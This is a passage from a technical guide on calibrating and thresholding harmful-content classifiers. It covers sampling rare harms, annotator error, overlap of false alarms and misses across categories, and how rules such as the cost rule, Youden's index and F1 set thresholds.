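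The formula also assumes independent random draws from the category's harmful messages. Examples found because the classifier gave them high scores are useless here, since the classifier already catches them. Fifty-nine messages from three users aren't 59 independent examples. Karne and Balaji had 175 robot runs at each level of wording, but these came from only 35 harmful reasons, so they computed their uncertainty by resampling reasons instead of runs.

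### Finding rare harms and reweighting them

Random sampling is a slow way to collect 59 examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 118,000 messages. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot when events are this rare.

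Markov and colleagues selected some messages for labelling at random, some because they scored high in a category, and some because their score was close to 0.5. About 40% of the selected messages had an undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the selected messages, compared with 0.09% of the random sample.

A sample like this no longer resembles the traffic, so the operator has to record each message's probability of selection and weight the message by the inverse of that probability. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this with daily samples, using the risk score to help select items for review but never as a label. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), selecting messages with a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but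 doesn't bias it, as long as people label random messages within every score band.

Here is a day on the invented service with a single score, a threshold of 2.326, and 8,000 labels spread unevenly over four bands:

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful found | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.326 and above | 14,715 | 4,765 | 500 | 162 | 29 |
| 2 to 2.326 | 12,807 | 121 | 2,000 | 19 | 6.4 |
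| 1 to 2 | 135,333 | 107 | 5,000 | 4 | 27 |
| Below 1 | 837,145 | 7 | 500 | 0 | 1,674 |

The unweighted miss rate is 23 out of 185, or 12%. The weighted rate is about 230 out of 5,000, or 4.6%, close to the true 4.7%. A random sample of 8,000 would contain 40 harmful messages, only two of them missed, so the uneven sample is much more informative. The weighted estimate is still rough, with a 95% range of about 2% to 7%, because each of the four messages in the third band stands for 27. A harmful message rarely turns up in the lowest band, but when one does, it adds 1,674 misses to the estimate. The formula with (1 − a)^n doesn't apply to weighted samples.

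*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates the same technique outside moderation. Taking 60 observations from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, and the estimate remained correct on average.

### Labels for every category

Many labelled sets come from review queues where one team checks messages for hate but nobody checks them for violence. A message can then be marked "yes", "no" or "not annotated" in each category, the same three states that *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) describes for images. People often treat "not annotated" as "no", but *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) notes that this creates false negatives in the labels.

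Suppose a calibration set has 200 messages that are both hateful and violent, but only the hate team has reviewed them. The data will show no overlap between hate and violence. If the classifier correctly flags 190 of them for violence, all 190 will count as false alarms, and the ten it misses will count as correct. The operator may then raise the violence threshold to reduce false alarms, even though those flags were correct.

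Leaving out messages that weren't checked for every category can also skew the calibration set. If annotators check for violence only when a message looks violent, the fully labelled messages will fall into several harm categories at once more often than messages in real traffic do.

Targeted sampling can also inflate overlap. In Markov and colleagues' random sample, the shares of the eight categories add up to 3.3%, about the same as the share of messages with any undesired label. In their targeted sample, the shares add up to 54%, though only 40% of the messages had an undesired label, so many must have had several. This makes sense, because a message that belongs to several categories has several chances of a high score. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021) observes that collecting a fixed number of examples per category erases the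 real distribution of categories, while leaving out labels at random preserves it. Some test sets have unnatural overlap on purpose. *GMP* (2026), with 1,400 items, contains many messages that break several rules at once, which is good for testing whether a moderator finds all the violations but can't be used to estimate how often they occur together.

The solution is to have annotators check every category on a random sample of traffic and on every harmful message they find, and to record "not checked" as a separate value. The selection weights can then be used to estimate overlap between categories, just as they are used to estimate misses.

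### When annotators disagree

Whether an unflagged message counts as a miss depends on who labelled it. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 public comments, each labelled with the share of raters who called it toxic. Under the usual majority rule, a comment counts as harmful if at least 50% of raters call it toxic, so one at 49% counts as harmless. When the model gave a comment a score of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average called it toxic. Many of the model's "false alarms" are therefore comments that nearly half the raters called toxic.

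When there are few annotators, the label a contested message gets depends partly on luck. If 40% of people would call a message harmful, a majority of a three-person panel will call it harmful 35% of the time, and a majority of a 15-person panel 21% of the time. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item. That is too expensive for a whole calibration set, but an operator could afford it for harmful messages the classifier appears to have missed and for messages near a threshold. The model's confidence is a poor guide to which messages are contested. In Yadav's test, it did no better than chance at identifying the comments raters disagreed about.

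Yadav also multiplies the penalty for leaving a comment up by the share of raters who call it toxic, so leaving up a comment that 30% of raters call toxic counts as 0.3 of a miss. This seems fair for insults, where offence is a matter of opinion. It is harder to defend for suicide risk, where the few raters who see the danger may be the ones with training. But experts disagree too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

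Other disagreements are plain mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a blind second labelling reclassified 16 of 74 apparent misses as non-misses. A few such mistakes can make the zero-miss test unreliable. If 2% of the 59 examples labelled harmful are really harmless, a group that should pass 80% of the time passes only about 27% of the time.

Operators who know their annotators' error rates can correct for them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) does this for image labels with

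p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c).

In moderation, p_obs is the share of messages that annotators call harmful, f_w is the share of harmless messages they wrongly call harmful, and f_c is the share of harmful messages they miss. Suppose annotators call 0.5% of messages harmful and miss 29% of the harmful ones. If they never call a harmless message harmful, the true share of harmful messages is 0.70%. If they do so for just 0.3% of harmless messages, the true share is 0.28%. When harm is rare, wrongly calling harmless messages harmful matters far more than missing harmful ones, and annotators who are over 99% accurate can still make that mistake too often.

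Almost all randomly chosen labels are correct "no" labels, so Markov and colleagues stopped auditing random samples. Instead, for each category, they audited ten messages that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model gave a probability above 50%. An audit for calibration should also include some messages with low scores. Rechecking only the cases where the model and annotator disagree mostly removes apparent errors and misses every case where both are wrong.

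Language models can do some of the labelling, but they need the same checks. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 English benchmark items under written policies, and both agreed closely with the existing labels (kappa was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models overlooked about 80% of the 46 Bengali posts that people had labelled hateful. The sample is small, but an operator who had used these models as annotators would have counted most of the hateful posts the classifier missed as harmless. The risk is greatest when the annotator and classifier are similar models, because they will tend to overlook the same messages.

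### Can the scores take a threshold?

With a labelled set, the operator can check whether the scores are fine-grained enough where the threshold will go. Saturated scores, which are almost always at 0 or 1, are too coarse. If 3% of harmless messages get a score of exactly 1, the operator must either accept a false-alarm rate of at least 3% or flag nothing.

The reasoning guard that Na tested, whose scores are nearly all saturated, kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm budget. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives its score in a single pass without reasoning first. Its scores spread over the whole range, so an operator can still tune it. (Na supports this with the spread and calibration of the scores. A recall figure at the same 1% budget would have been stronger evidence.)

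Sometimes scores saturate only because of rounding. A probability computed from the logits u for "unsafe" and s for "safe" rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once u exceeds s by about 17, and in the 16-bit format bfloat16 once it exceeds s by about 6. Storing the difference u − s keeps the order of the messages, but this won't help if the difference is mostly noise. When Karne and Balaji read token probabilities from gpt-oss-safeguard, the 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Under one policy, the model flagged 11 of 51 bluntly harmful instructions in some runs but not in others, so they ran everything three times and took the majority verdict.

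A simple test is to list the false-alarm rates that the guard can reach on the harmless sample. If they jump from 0.2% to 4%, no threshold will give a 1% rate. Scoring the same messages twice shows whether verdicts near the threshold are stable.

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Setting a threshold requires only that the scores rank messages well, which they can do without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers it tested, but had less reliable confidence estimates.

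Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)) by a constant T. Hu fitted T for six general-purpose models and got values from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. The scaling reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it did not change the order of the messages or any decision at the 0.5 cutoff.

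A well-calibrated model can still rank items badly. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error, 0.168, but on the half of the items where each model was most confident, its error rate was 8.4%, compared with 24.7% for OLMo. An average calibration error can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

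An operator who derives a threshold from the costs of the two errors needs calibrated probabilities, and these depend on the share of messages that are harmful. About half of Hu's items are harmful. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on such a set, an item with that score has a 90% chance of being harmful. On the invented service, where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, the same score means a 4.3% chance. The operator should therefore fit the temperature, and a constant shift in the log-odds, on the service's own traffic with the selection weights included. Operators who set thresholds by counting errors on the calibration set can skip this step.

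## Measuring how far the categories overlap

With all ten thresholds at 2.326, each category of the invented service flags 1% of harmless messages, and together they flag 3.9%. The combined rate could have been anything from 1% to 10%, depending on how often the categories raise false alarms on the same messages, so the operator has to measure this overlap. Categories can also overlap in their labels or their misses, and an operator can easily measure one of those by mistake.

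### Labels, false alarms and misses

Labels overlap when a message truly belongs to several categories. Sometimes the definitions make this inevitable. OpenAI defines threatening hate as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm, so every message in that category is also hate. Sexual content involving minors and graphic violence are also subsets of broader categories.

False alarms overlap when one harmless message sets off several categories. Markov and colleagues found that words such as "black" could raise both the hate score and the violence score, even in a sentence about disliking black cats. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a guard's genuine false alarms on five benchmarks came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts. A word like "kill" could plausibly trigger the violence, threats and self-harm categories at once.

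Misses overlap when several categories fail to flag the same harmful message. The guard in *GLiGuard* was weakest on jailbreaks and role-play that hide a harmful request in an elaborate story. A story can hide any kind of harm, so every category that should flag the message may well miss it.

Correlations between labels can't give the any-category false-alarm rate, because labels can overlap strongly while false alarms hardly overlap at all. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages are hateful and 50 are violent, including 40 that are both. The correlation between the two labels is 0.80. The other 9,940 messages are harmless, and each category's classifier wrongly flags 100 of them. The any-category false-alarm rate is about 1% if both classifiers flag the same 100 messages, and about 2% if they flag different ones. The label correlation is 0.80 either way, because every harmless message is labeled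 "no" in both categories.

Research on multi-label classification distinguishes two kinds of dependence between labels. Two labels may depend on each other across a whole dataset, or they may still do so once the message is known. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) cites evaluations in which the second kind was rarer. The second kind is also hard to measure. *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data* (2025) found that the multivariate probit, a standard statistical model for this purpose, doesn't measure it directly. Both kinds describe the labels, but an operator needs to know about the classifier's mistakes.

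### The limits on the combined rate

Let a_c be the false-alarm rate of category c. Every harmless message that c flags also counts towards the any-category rate, so the any-category rate is at least as high as the largest a_c. Adding up all the a_c counts a message once for each category that flags it, so the sum is at least as high as the any-category rate:

largest a_c ≤ any-category rate ≤ sum of all a_c.

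If the categories raise their alarms independently, the rate is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − a_c). For the invented service, with each category at 1%, the possibilities are:

| How the alarms fall | Any-category rate | Harmless messages flagged a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten on the same messages | 1% | 9,950 |
| Together within each of four independent groups | 3.94% | 39,207 |
| All ten independently | 9.56% | 95,140 |
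| Never two on the same message | 10% | 99,500 |

A table of single-category rates would be the same in all four cases. If the categories are independent, the combined rate is very close to the upper limit, because two independent alarms with 1% rates seldom go off on the same message. An operator with no data on overlap might as well add up the rates, which is simpler than assuming independence and never underestimates the combined rate.

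The average of the ten rates also stays at 1% throughout, so a classifier's average error per category does not reveal the problem. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) describes a similar result for training. A classifier can minimise its average error per label without accounting for how the labels depend on each other, but it has to account for this if the aim is to get every label right at once.

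### When a second category catches a miss

Fewer people get flagged when the categories' false alarms overlap, but more harm gets through when their misses do. The service misses a harmful message only if every category it belongs to fails to flag it, so the miss rate for such messages can be no higher than the lowest miss rate among their categories and may be far lower.

Suppose, unlike in the invented service, that all 5,000 harmful messages a day belonged to both hate and violence, and that each category missed 4.7% of them:

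| How the two categories fail | Messages missed a day |
| --- | --- |
| Never on the same message | 0 |
| Independently | 11 |
| Mostly on the same wording | 160 |
| Always on the same message | 235 |

The third row shows a hypothetical case in which 5% of the harmful messages contain a request hidden in a story. Each category misses 80% of these and 0.75% of the rest, which still comes to 4.7% overall. The two categories fail independently within each type of message, yet both miss the same 3.2% of all harmful messages, so one difficult kind of wording can remove most of the benefit of a second category.

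The invented service matches the last row. Harmful messages get the same score in every category of their group, so three self-harm categories catch no more of them than one would.

When a message violates several categories, a classifier can miss one and still flag the message under another. In *GMP*, 81% of the 980 harmful items contain several violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.79 on this dataset when all the labels were pooled, but only 0.54 when each category counted equally. It did well on common violations such as insults and badly on rarer ones such as drug abuse. If another category catches the message, a missed category matters only if it would have changed the response.

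### What published data show

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran the OpenAI moderation model of the time on a million real conversations with 25 language models. It flagged 33,968 conversations for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. These add up to 69,088, but only 54,427 different conversations had a flag. The limits from above can be applied to these figures:

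| | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Largest single category | 3.40% |
| At least one category (actual) | 5.44% |
| At least one category, if all five were independent | 6.76% |
| Sum of the five categories | 6.91% |

The categories overlap by about two-fifths of the maximum possible given these five rates. The overlap may be smaller within single messages, because a conversation flagged for hate in one message and violence in another counts as overlap here. The counts also include false alarms. The dataset has the moderation output for every message, so anyone can redo the count by message, but separating out the false alarms would require labels.

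Overlap can be much stronger where people assign the labels. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) describes about 160,000 hand-labelled Wikipedia comments. Around 17,000 have at least one harmful label, and the listed label counts add up to 33,503, or about two per harmful comment, mostly because the broad label "toxic" covers 15,294 comments. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), 59.62% of posts about US elections have at least one harm label and 22.20% have at least two, so 37% of the posts with a harm label have more than one.

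Other datasets come with correlations between labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 categories of harm in questions and answers, and reports a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech. Violence also has a notable correlation with "non-violent unethical behavior" in that dataset, because the violence category includes incitement and help with crimes. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories and reports a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, while most other pairs have low or negative correlations.

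These correlations would be different on a real service. More than half of the *BeaverTails* items are harmful, and the correlations depend on how much of the data is harmful. Two categories that never apply to the same message have a correlation of −0.25 if each makes up 20% of a dataset, but −0.001 if each makes up 0.1% of traffic. The prompts in *PKU-SafeRLHF* were also generated separately for each category, which may have reduced the overlap between categories.

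### Counting joint alarms

To measure how far false alarms overlap, the operator needs the harmless sample from the calibration set and the thresholds that the service intends to use:

1. Score every harmless message in every category and record which thresholds it reaches.
2. Count the messages with at least one flag. Their share is the any-category false-alarm rate.
3. For each pair of categories, count the messages that both flag.
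4. For each category, count the messages that no other category flags.

On 10,000 harmless messages, the invented service raises about 1,000 flags, but they fall on only 394 messages. Two categories in the same group flag the same 100 messages, while two from different groups share about one. No category is the only one to flag a message, so raising a single threshold wouldn't spare any user a false alarm. The operator would have to raise every threshold in the group.

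The correlation between two scores can't replace these counts. It describes all messages, most of which score far below any threshold, while alarms depend only on the highest scores. Here are two pairs of categories whose scores on harmless messages both have a correlation of 0.5:

| How the two scores are related | Alarms shared if each flags 1% | Alarms shared if each flags 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
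| Jointly normal | 13% | 5% |
| Identical on a random half of messages, independent on the rest | 50% | 50% |

With both thresholds set to flag 1%, the first pair flags 1.87% of harmless messages and the second 1.50%. On the invented service's traffic, the difference is about 3,700 people a day if each message comes from a different person. The first row also shows why overlap has to be counted at the intended thresholds. Using the overlap measured at more lenient thresholds could underestimate the combined rate.

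In real data too, two categories' scores can correlate strongly even when most comments flagged for one are not flagged for the other. Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, scored 9,930 Reddit comments with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The scores for severe toxicity and insults had a correlation above 0.7. But at a threshold of 0.5, Detoxify flagged 185 comments for severe toxicity and 2,244 for insults, so at most about 8% of the comments flagged for insults could also have been flagged for severe toxicity.

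Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain the counts are. The operator draws 10,000 messages at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recounts. The operator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. For the invented service's any-category rate, the interval would be about 3.6% to 4.3%. Each draw has to keep a message's ten scores together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap. If a few users wrote many of the messages, it is better to draw users instead of individual messages.

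The bootstrap fails when two categories share no alarms in the sample. Redrawing the same messages can never produce a shared alarm, so the interval runs from zero to zero. The formula used earlier for misses, (1 − a)^n ≤ 0.05, gives a more realistic upper limit. For a sample of 10,000, it puts the share of messages flagged by both categories at no more than 0.03%. If each category flags 1% of harmless messages, at most 3% of its alarms are shared, which hardly matters. If each flags only 0.1%, up to 30% could be shared, and the operator would need a sample ten times as large to lower that limit to 3%.

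### The effective number of categories

Geneticists and other biologists who run thousands of correlated tests often summarise the overlap in one figure, the effective number of tests. Peluso, Glen and Ebbels (2021), in *Multiple-testing correction in metabolome-wide association studies*, divide the permitted chance of any false positive by the threshold that each test needs to stay within it. The equivalent for moderation is

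effective number = limit on the any-category rate ÷ false-alarm rate allowed in each category.

To keep the any-category rate at 1%, each category of the invented service can flag 0.251% of harmless messages. Dividing 1% by 0.251% gives an effective number of categories of 3.98, close to the actual number of independent groups, which is four.

Calculating it this way requires the joint alarms. Several shortcuts use only the correlation matrix of the scores and its eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For the invented service the eigenvalues are 3, 3, 2, 2 and six zeros. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives two common formulas. The one usually named after Nyholt is

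effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ) / k),

where k is the number of categories and Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues, here 1.78. The result is 8.4, more than twice the right answer. Li and Ji's formula counts one for every eigenvalue of at least 1, adds any fractional parts, and gets exactly 4. An operator who trusted the 8.4 would allow each category only 0.12% false alarms and miss about 840 harmful messages a day, when 580 misses would have been enough to meet the limit.

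The formulas disagree on real data too. For 655 measurements from blood samples, Peluso and colleagues obtained an effective number of 352 by repeatedly shuffling the data, which they treat as the reference. Four published formulas gave 201, 226, 435 and 611. Their own formula gave 345, but on a larger set of 30,590 measurements it gave 11,570, against a reference of 16,014. If the limit on false alarms is firm, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because the resulting thresholds will exceed the limit. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* warns that one way of estimating the effective number relies on an assumption that theory doesn't guarantee, and that false positives can exceed the limit when the assumption fails.

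*DisCo P-ad* uses distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships but still describes all the scores, not just the highest. The effective number also can't show which categories overlap, and it changes with the thresholds. For two jointly normal scores with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.68 when each category flags 10% of harmless messages and 1.95 when each flags 0.1%.

Biologists use the shortcuts because shuffling tens of thousands of measurements takes a lot of computing. With ten categories and 10,000 messages, counting the alarms takes seconds, so an operator has little reason to estimate the overlap from a correlation matrix. Some methods for setting thresholds don't need an effective number. For example, the correction in *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2025) uses the joint ranking of the calibration scores. Some conformal methods also model the dependence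 between labels.

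## Setting each category's threshold separately

The simplest way to set ten thresholds is to pick one rule and apply it to each category separately. Six rules are common. In their formulas, p is the probability that a message belongs to the category, t is the threshold, and α is a limit that the operator chooses. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses.

| Rule | Formula | What it optimises |
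| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Flag if p ≥ 0.5 | Total number of errors, if p is calibrated |
| Cost rule | Flag if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss) | Expected cost, if p is calibrated |
| Youden's index | Highest value of recall − false-alarm rate | Sum of the false-alarm and miss rates |
| F1 | Highest value of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | A balance of precision and recall |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | Lowest t with a false-alarm rate of at most α | Recall, within a limit on false alarms |
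| Fixed recall | Highest t with a recall of at least 1 − α | False alarms, within a limit on misses |

On the invented service, with a single score for all harm, the number of false alarms differs by a factor of about 50 between the rules:

| Rule | Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Precision | Implied C_miss ÷ C_false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default of 0.5 | 3.323 | 443 | 1,247 | 89% | 1 |
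| Highest F1 | 3.232 | 612 | 1,106 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Cost rule, a miss ten times as bad | 2.748 | 2,986 | 526 | 60% | 10 |
| Recall of 95% | 2.355 | 9,211 | 250 | 34% | 48 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 2.326 | 9,950 | 235 | 32% | 54 |
| Youden's index | 2.000 | 22,636 | 114 | 18% | 199 |

The last column shows how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would have to be for the cost rule to give the same threshold. An operator who picks another rule accepts that ratio, usually without seeing it.

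### The default of 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm and the probabilities are right for the service's own traffic. Often neither is true. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a threshold of 0.5 on the invented service corresponds to a score of 2 instead of 3.323, and the system flags 22,636 harmless messages a day instead of 443.

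Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guards on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model used as a guard without further training, flagged too much at almost any threshold.

The same threshold can also produce different miss rates in two models that do the same job. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared two detectors on the same photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

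Van Nooten, Kosar and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, classified texts by their similarity to each label. Thresholds tuned separately for each label did 46% better on average than a threshold of 0.5, and 14% better than earlier methods with one threshold for all labels. The 14% is the more useful figure, because a similarity isn't a probability and 0.5 was therefore not a sensible threshold.

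### The cost rule for two categories

Suppose the invented service gets 1,250 harmful messages a day in each of its four groups. The operator thinks that missing an insult is twice as bad as a false alarm, and that missing self-harm instructions is 100 times as bad. The cost rule gives these thresholds:

| | Insults | Self-harm instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if the probability exceeds | 33% | 0.99% |
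| Score threshold | 3.497 | 2.519 |
| False alarms a day | 234 | 5,861 |
| Misses a day | 384 | 87 |

If the operator used the insult threshold for self-harm too, the service would miss 384 self-harm messages a day instead of 87, and the total cost of its self-harm errors would be 2.7 times as high.

A threshold of 0.99% is only useful if the classifier can distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 0.1% chance, and many can't. *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard was wrong with over 90% confidence much more often than the paper's own guard. If a guard assigns a dangerous message a 99.9% probability of being safe, even a 1% threshold won't catch it. Temperature scaling lowers the average calibration error (from 4.3% to 1.5% when Na applied it to ResponseGuard), but it may not fix the few scores near 1%.

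Applying the cost rule to each category separately also ignores the other categories. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, each category's threshold is 9.1%. A message with a 5% chance of being hateful, a 5% chance of being violent and no chance of being both has a 10% chance of being harmful. It should be flagged, but it falls below both thresholds. The rule also counts a false alarm twice when two categories wrongly flag the same message, though the user gets only one refusal.

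### Youden's index and the lowest harmful score

Youden's index gives the false-alarm rate and the miss rate equal weight, however rare harm is. One miss therefore always counts as much as N false alarms, where N is the number of harmless messages per harmful one. On the invented service, N is 199 for all harm and 796 for a group with 1,250 harmful messages a day. A rare category gets a low threshold because it is rare, even if the harm is mild.

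Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, contrast this rule with a more cautious one that puts the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. They trained three guards and chose both thresholds on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts:

| Guard built on | Rule | Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
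| BERT | Lowest harmful score | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Lowest harmful score | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

To catch the last 14 harmful texts, the BERT guard had to flag 53 more harmless ones. At the same rates, the invented service would flag about 587,000 harmless messages a day instead of 59,700.

This perfect recall didn't extend to other texts from the same dataset, also known to be harmful, which scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below both thresholds for every guard. Some misses are expected, because if the threshold is the lowest of 100 harmful scores, a new harmful message from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring even lower. On average, about 98 of another 9,900 harmful texts would score below the threshold. With 95% confidence, the operator can say only that the true miss rate is at most 3%. The operator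 can no longer claim even this once attackers start writing messages unlike those in the sample.

The rule also gets worse as the operator collects more data, because a larger sample of harmful messages usually has a lower minimum score. On the invented service, the lowest of 100 harmful scores is typically about 1.54, and a threshold there flags 6% of harmless messages. The lowest of 1,000 is typically about 0.80, which flags 21%. If an annotator mislabels just one average harmless message as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0 and the system flags half of all harmless messages.

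### F1 and rare categories

F1 is the usual target in machine-learning papers, and people still use it to tune guards. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combines several small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, to detect malicious prompts. Each classifier uses the threshold τ that gives the highest F1 on its own calibration data. The system then replaces each probability p with p − τ + 0.5, which moves every threshold to 0.5, and averages the results.

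Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where such a threshold ends up. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of harmful messages plus the number of flagged ones. Flagging one more message with probability p of being harmful therefore adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is therefore

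t = F* / 2,

where F* is the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. On the invented service F* is 0.82, so the threshold is a probability of 0.41.

If the two Southeast Asian guards' scores had been calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both did far better than that on general prompts, where the areas under their precision-recall curves ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. So their scores must have been much too low for that data.

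The formula also shows that the best threshold depends on what share of the data is harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, the invented score has its highest F1 at a threshold of 1.989. On the service's real traffic, that threshold would flag about 23,200 harmless messages a day and give an F1 of 0.30, while the best threshold for that traffic would give 0.82.

The problem is worse for a rare category, because F* is low if the classifier does badly on it, and the threshold falls with F*. Tuning for F1 weights a miss 1.4 times as heavily as a false alarm when F* is 0.82, and 99 times as heavily when F* is 0.02. Lipton and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a classifier gives every message the same probability, flagging everything maximizes expected F1.

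They ran into this while assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. They tuned for macro F1, the average of all the labels' F1 values, and the system tagged more than a third of the test articles with "Platypus". The best F1 for that label was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. The overall result still looked fine because the average covered thousands of labels.

Tuning on a finite sample can also fail in the opposite direction. If the classifier is uninformative but its top-scoring message happens to be harmful, a threshold that flags only that message can beat one that flags everything. Lipton and colleagues show that this remains possible until the sample has about (1 − b)/b² messages, where b is the share that belong to the category. For a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic, that is about a million labelled messages. With fewer, the tuned threshold may flag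 almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the sample.

Lin and Lin (2023), in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*, give an example from real data. One label had only two positive examples in the validation set, and the classifier scored both in the middle of the negatives. F1 is zero when there are no correct flags, so any threshold that catches one positive beats every threshold that catches none, however many false alarms it raises. The threshold with the highest F1 caught one positive and raised 1,419 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.0014.

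This happened often on a dataset with about 31,000 labels, most of which had fewer than ten training examples. Tuning each label's threshold for F1 raised the average F1 per label from 0.02 to 0.08, but the rare labels produced so many false alarms that F1 over all the decisions pooled together fell from 0.26 to 0.02.

Their remedy is to add constants a and b to the formula:

smoothed F1 = (a + 2TP) / (b + 2TP + FP + FN).

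With a = b = 1, the threshold with 1,419 false alarms scores 0.002, while flagging nothing scores 0.33, so the tuned threshold moves above the highest negative score. When Lin and Lin chose the constants by cross-validation for all labels together, the pooled F1 on the large dataset rose to 0.31 and the average F1 per label rose to 0.13. Choosing them separately for each label brought back much of the overfitting.

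In moderation, this remedy stops a rare category from flooding the service with false alarms, but it may do so by no longer flagging anything in that category, which is bad if the category is bomb threats. Two examples aren't enough to estimate recall by any method. It is safer to set the threshold using harmless messages, which are plentiful, and to report the miss rate as unknown until there are more examples.

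### Fixed rates and the umbrella algorithm

To set a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator with 10,000 harmless messages could sort them by score and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Messages with equal scores must fall on the same side of the threshold. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies a similar rule to images. It keeps tied scores together and chooses the threshold that catches the most unsafe images while staying within the false-alarm limit on the training data. The limit may not hold on new data. Two ways of scoring the images, both set to a 10% limit, had false-alarm rates 0.86 percentage points apart on the test set.

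The 1% in the sample is only an estimate, and the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) demonstrated this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate within the limit, and cross-validation did no better.

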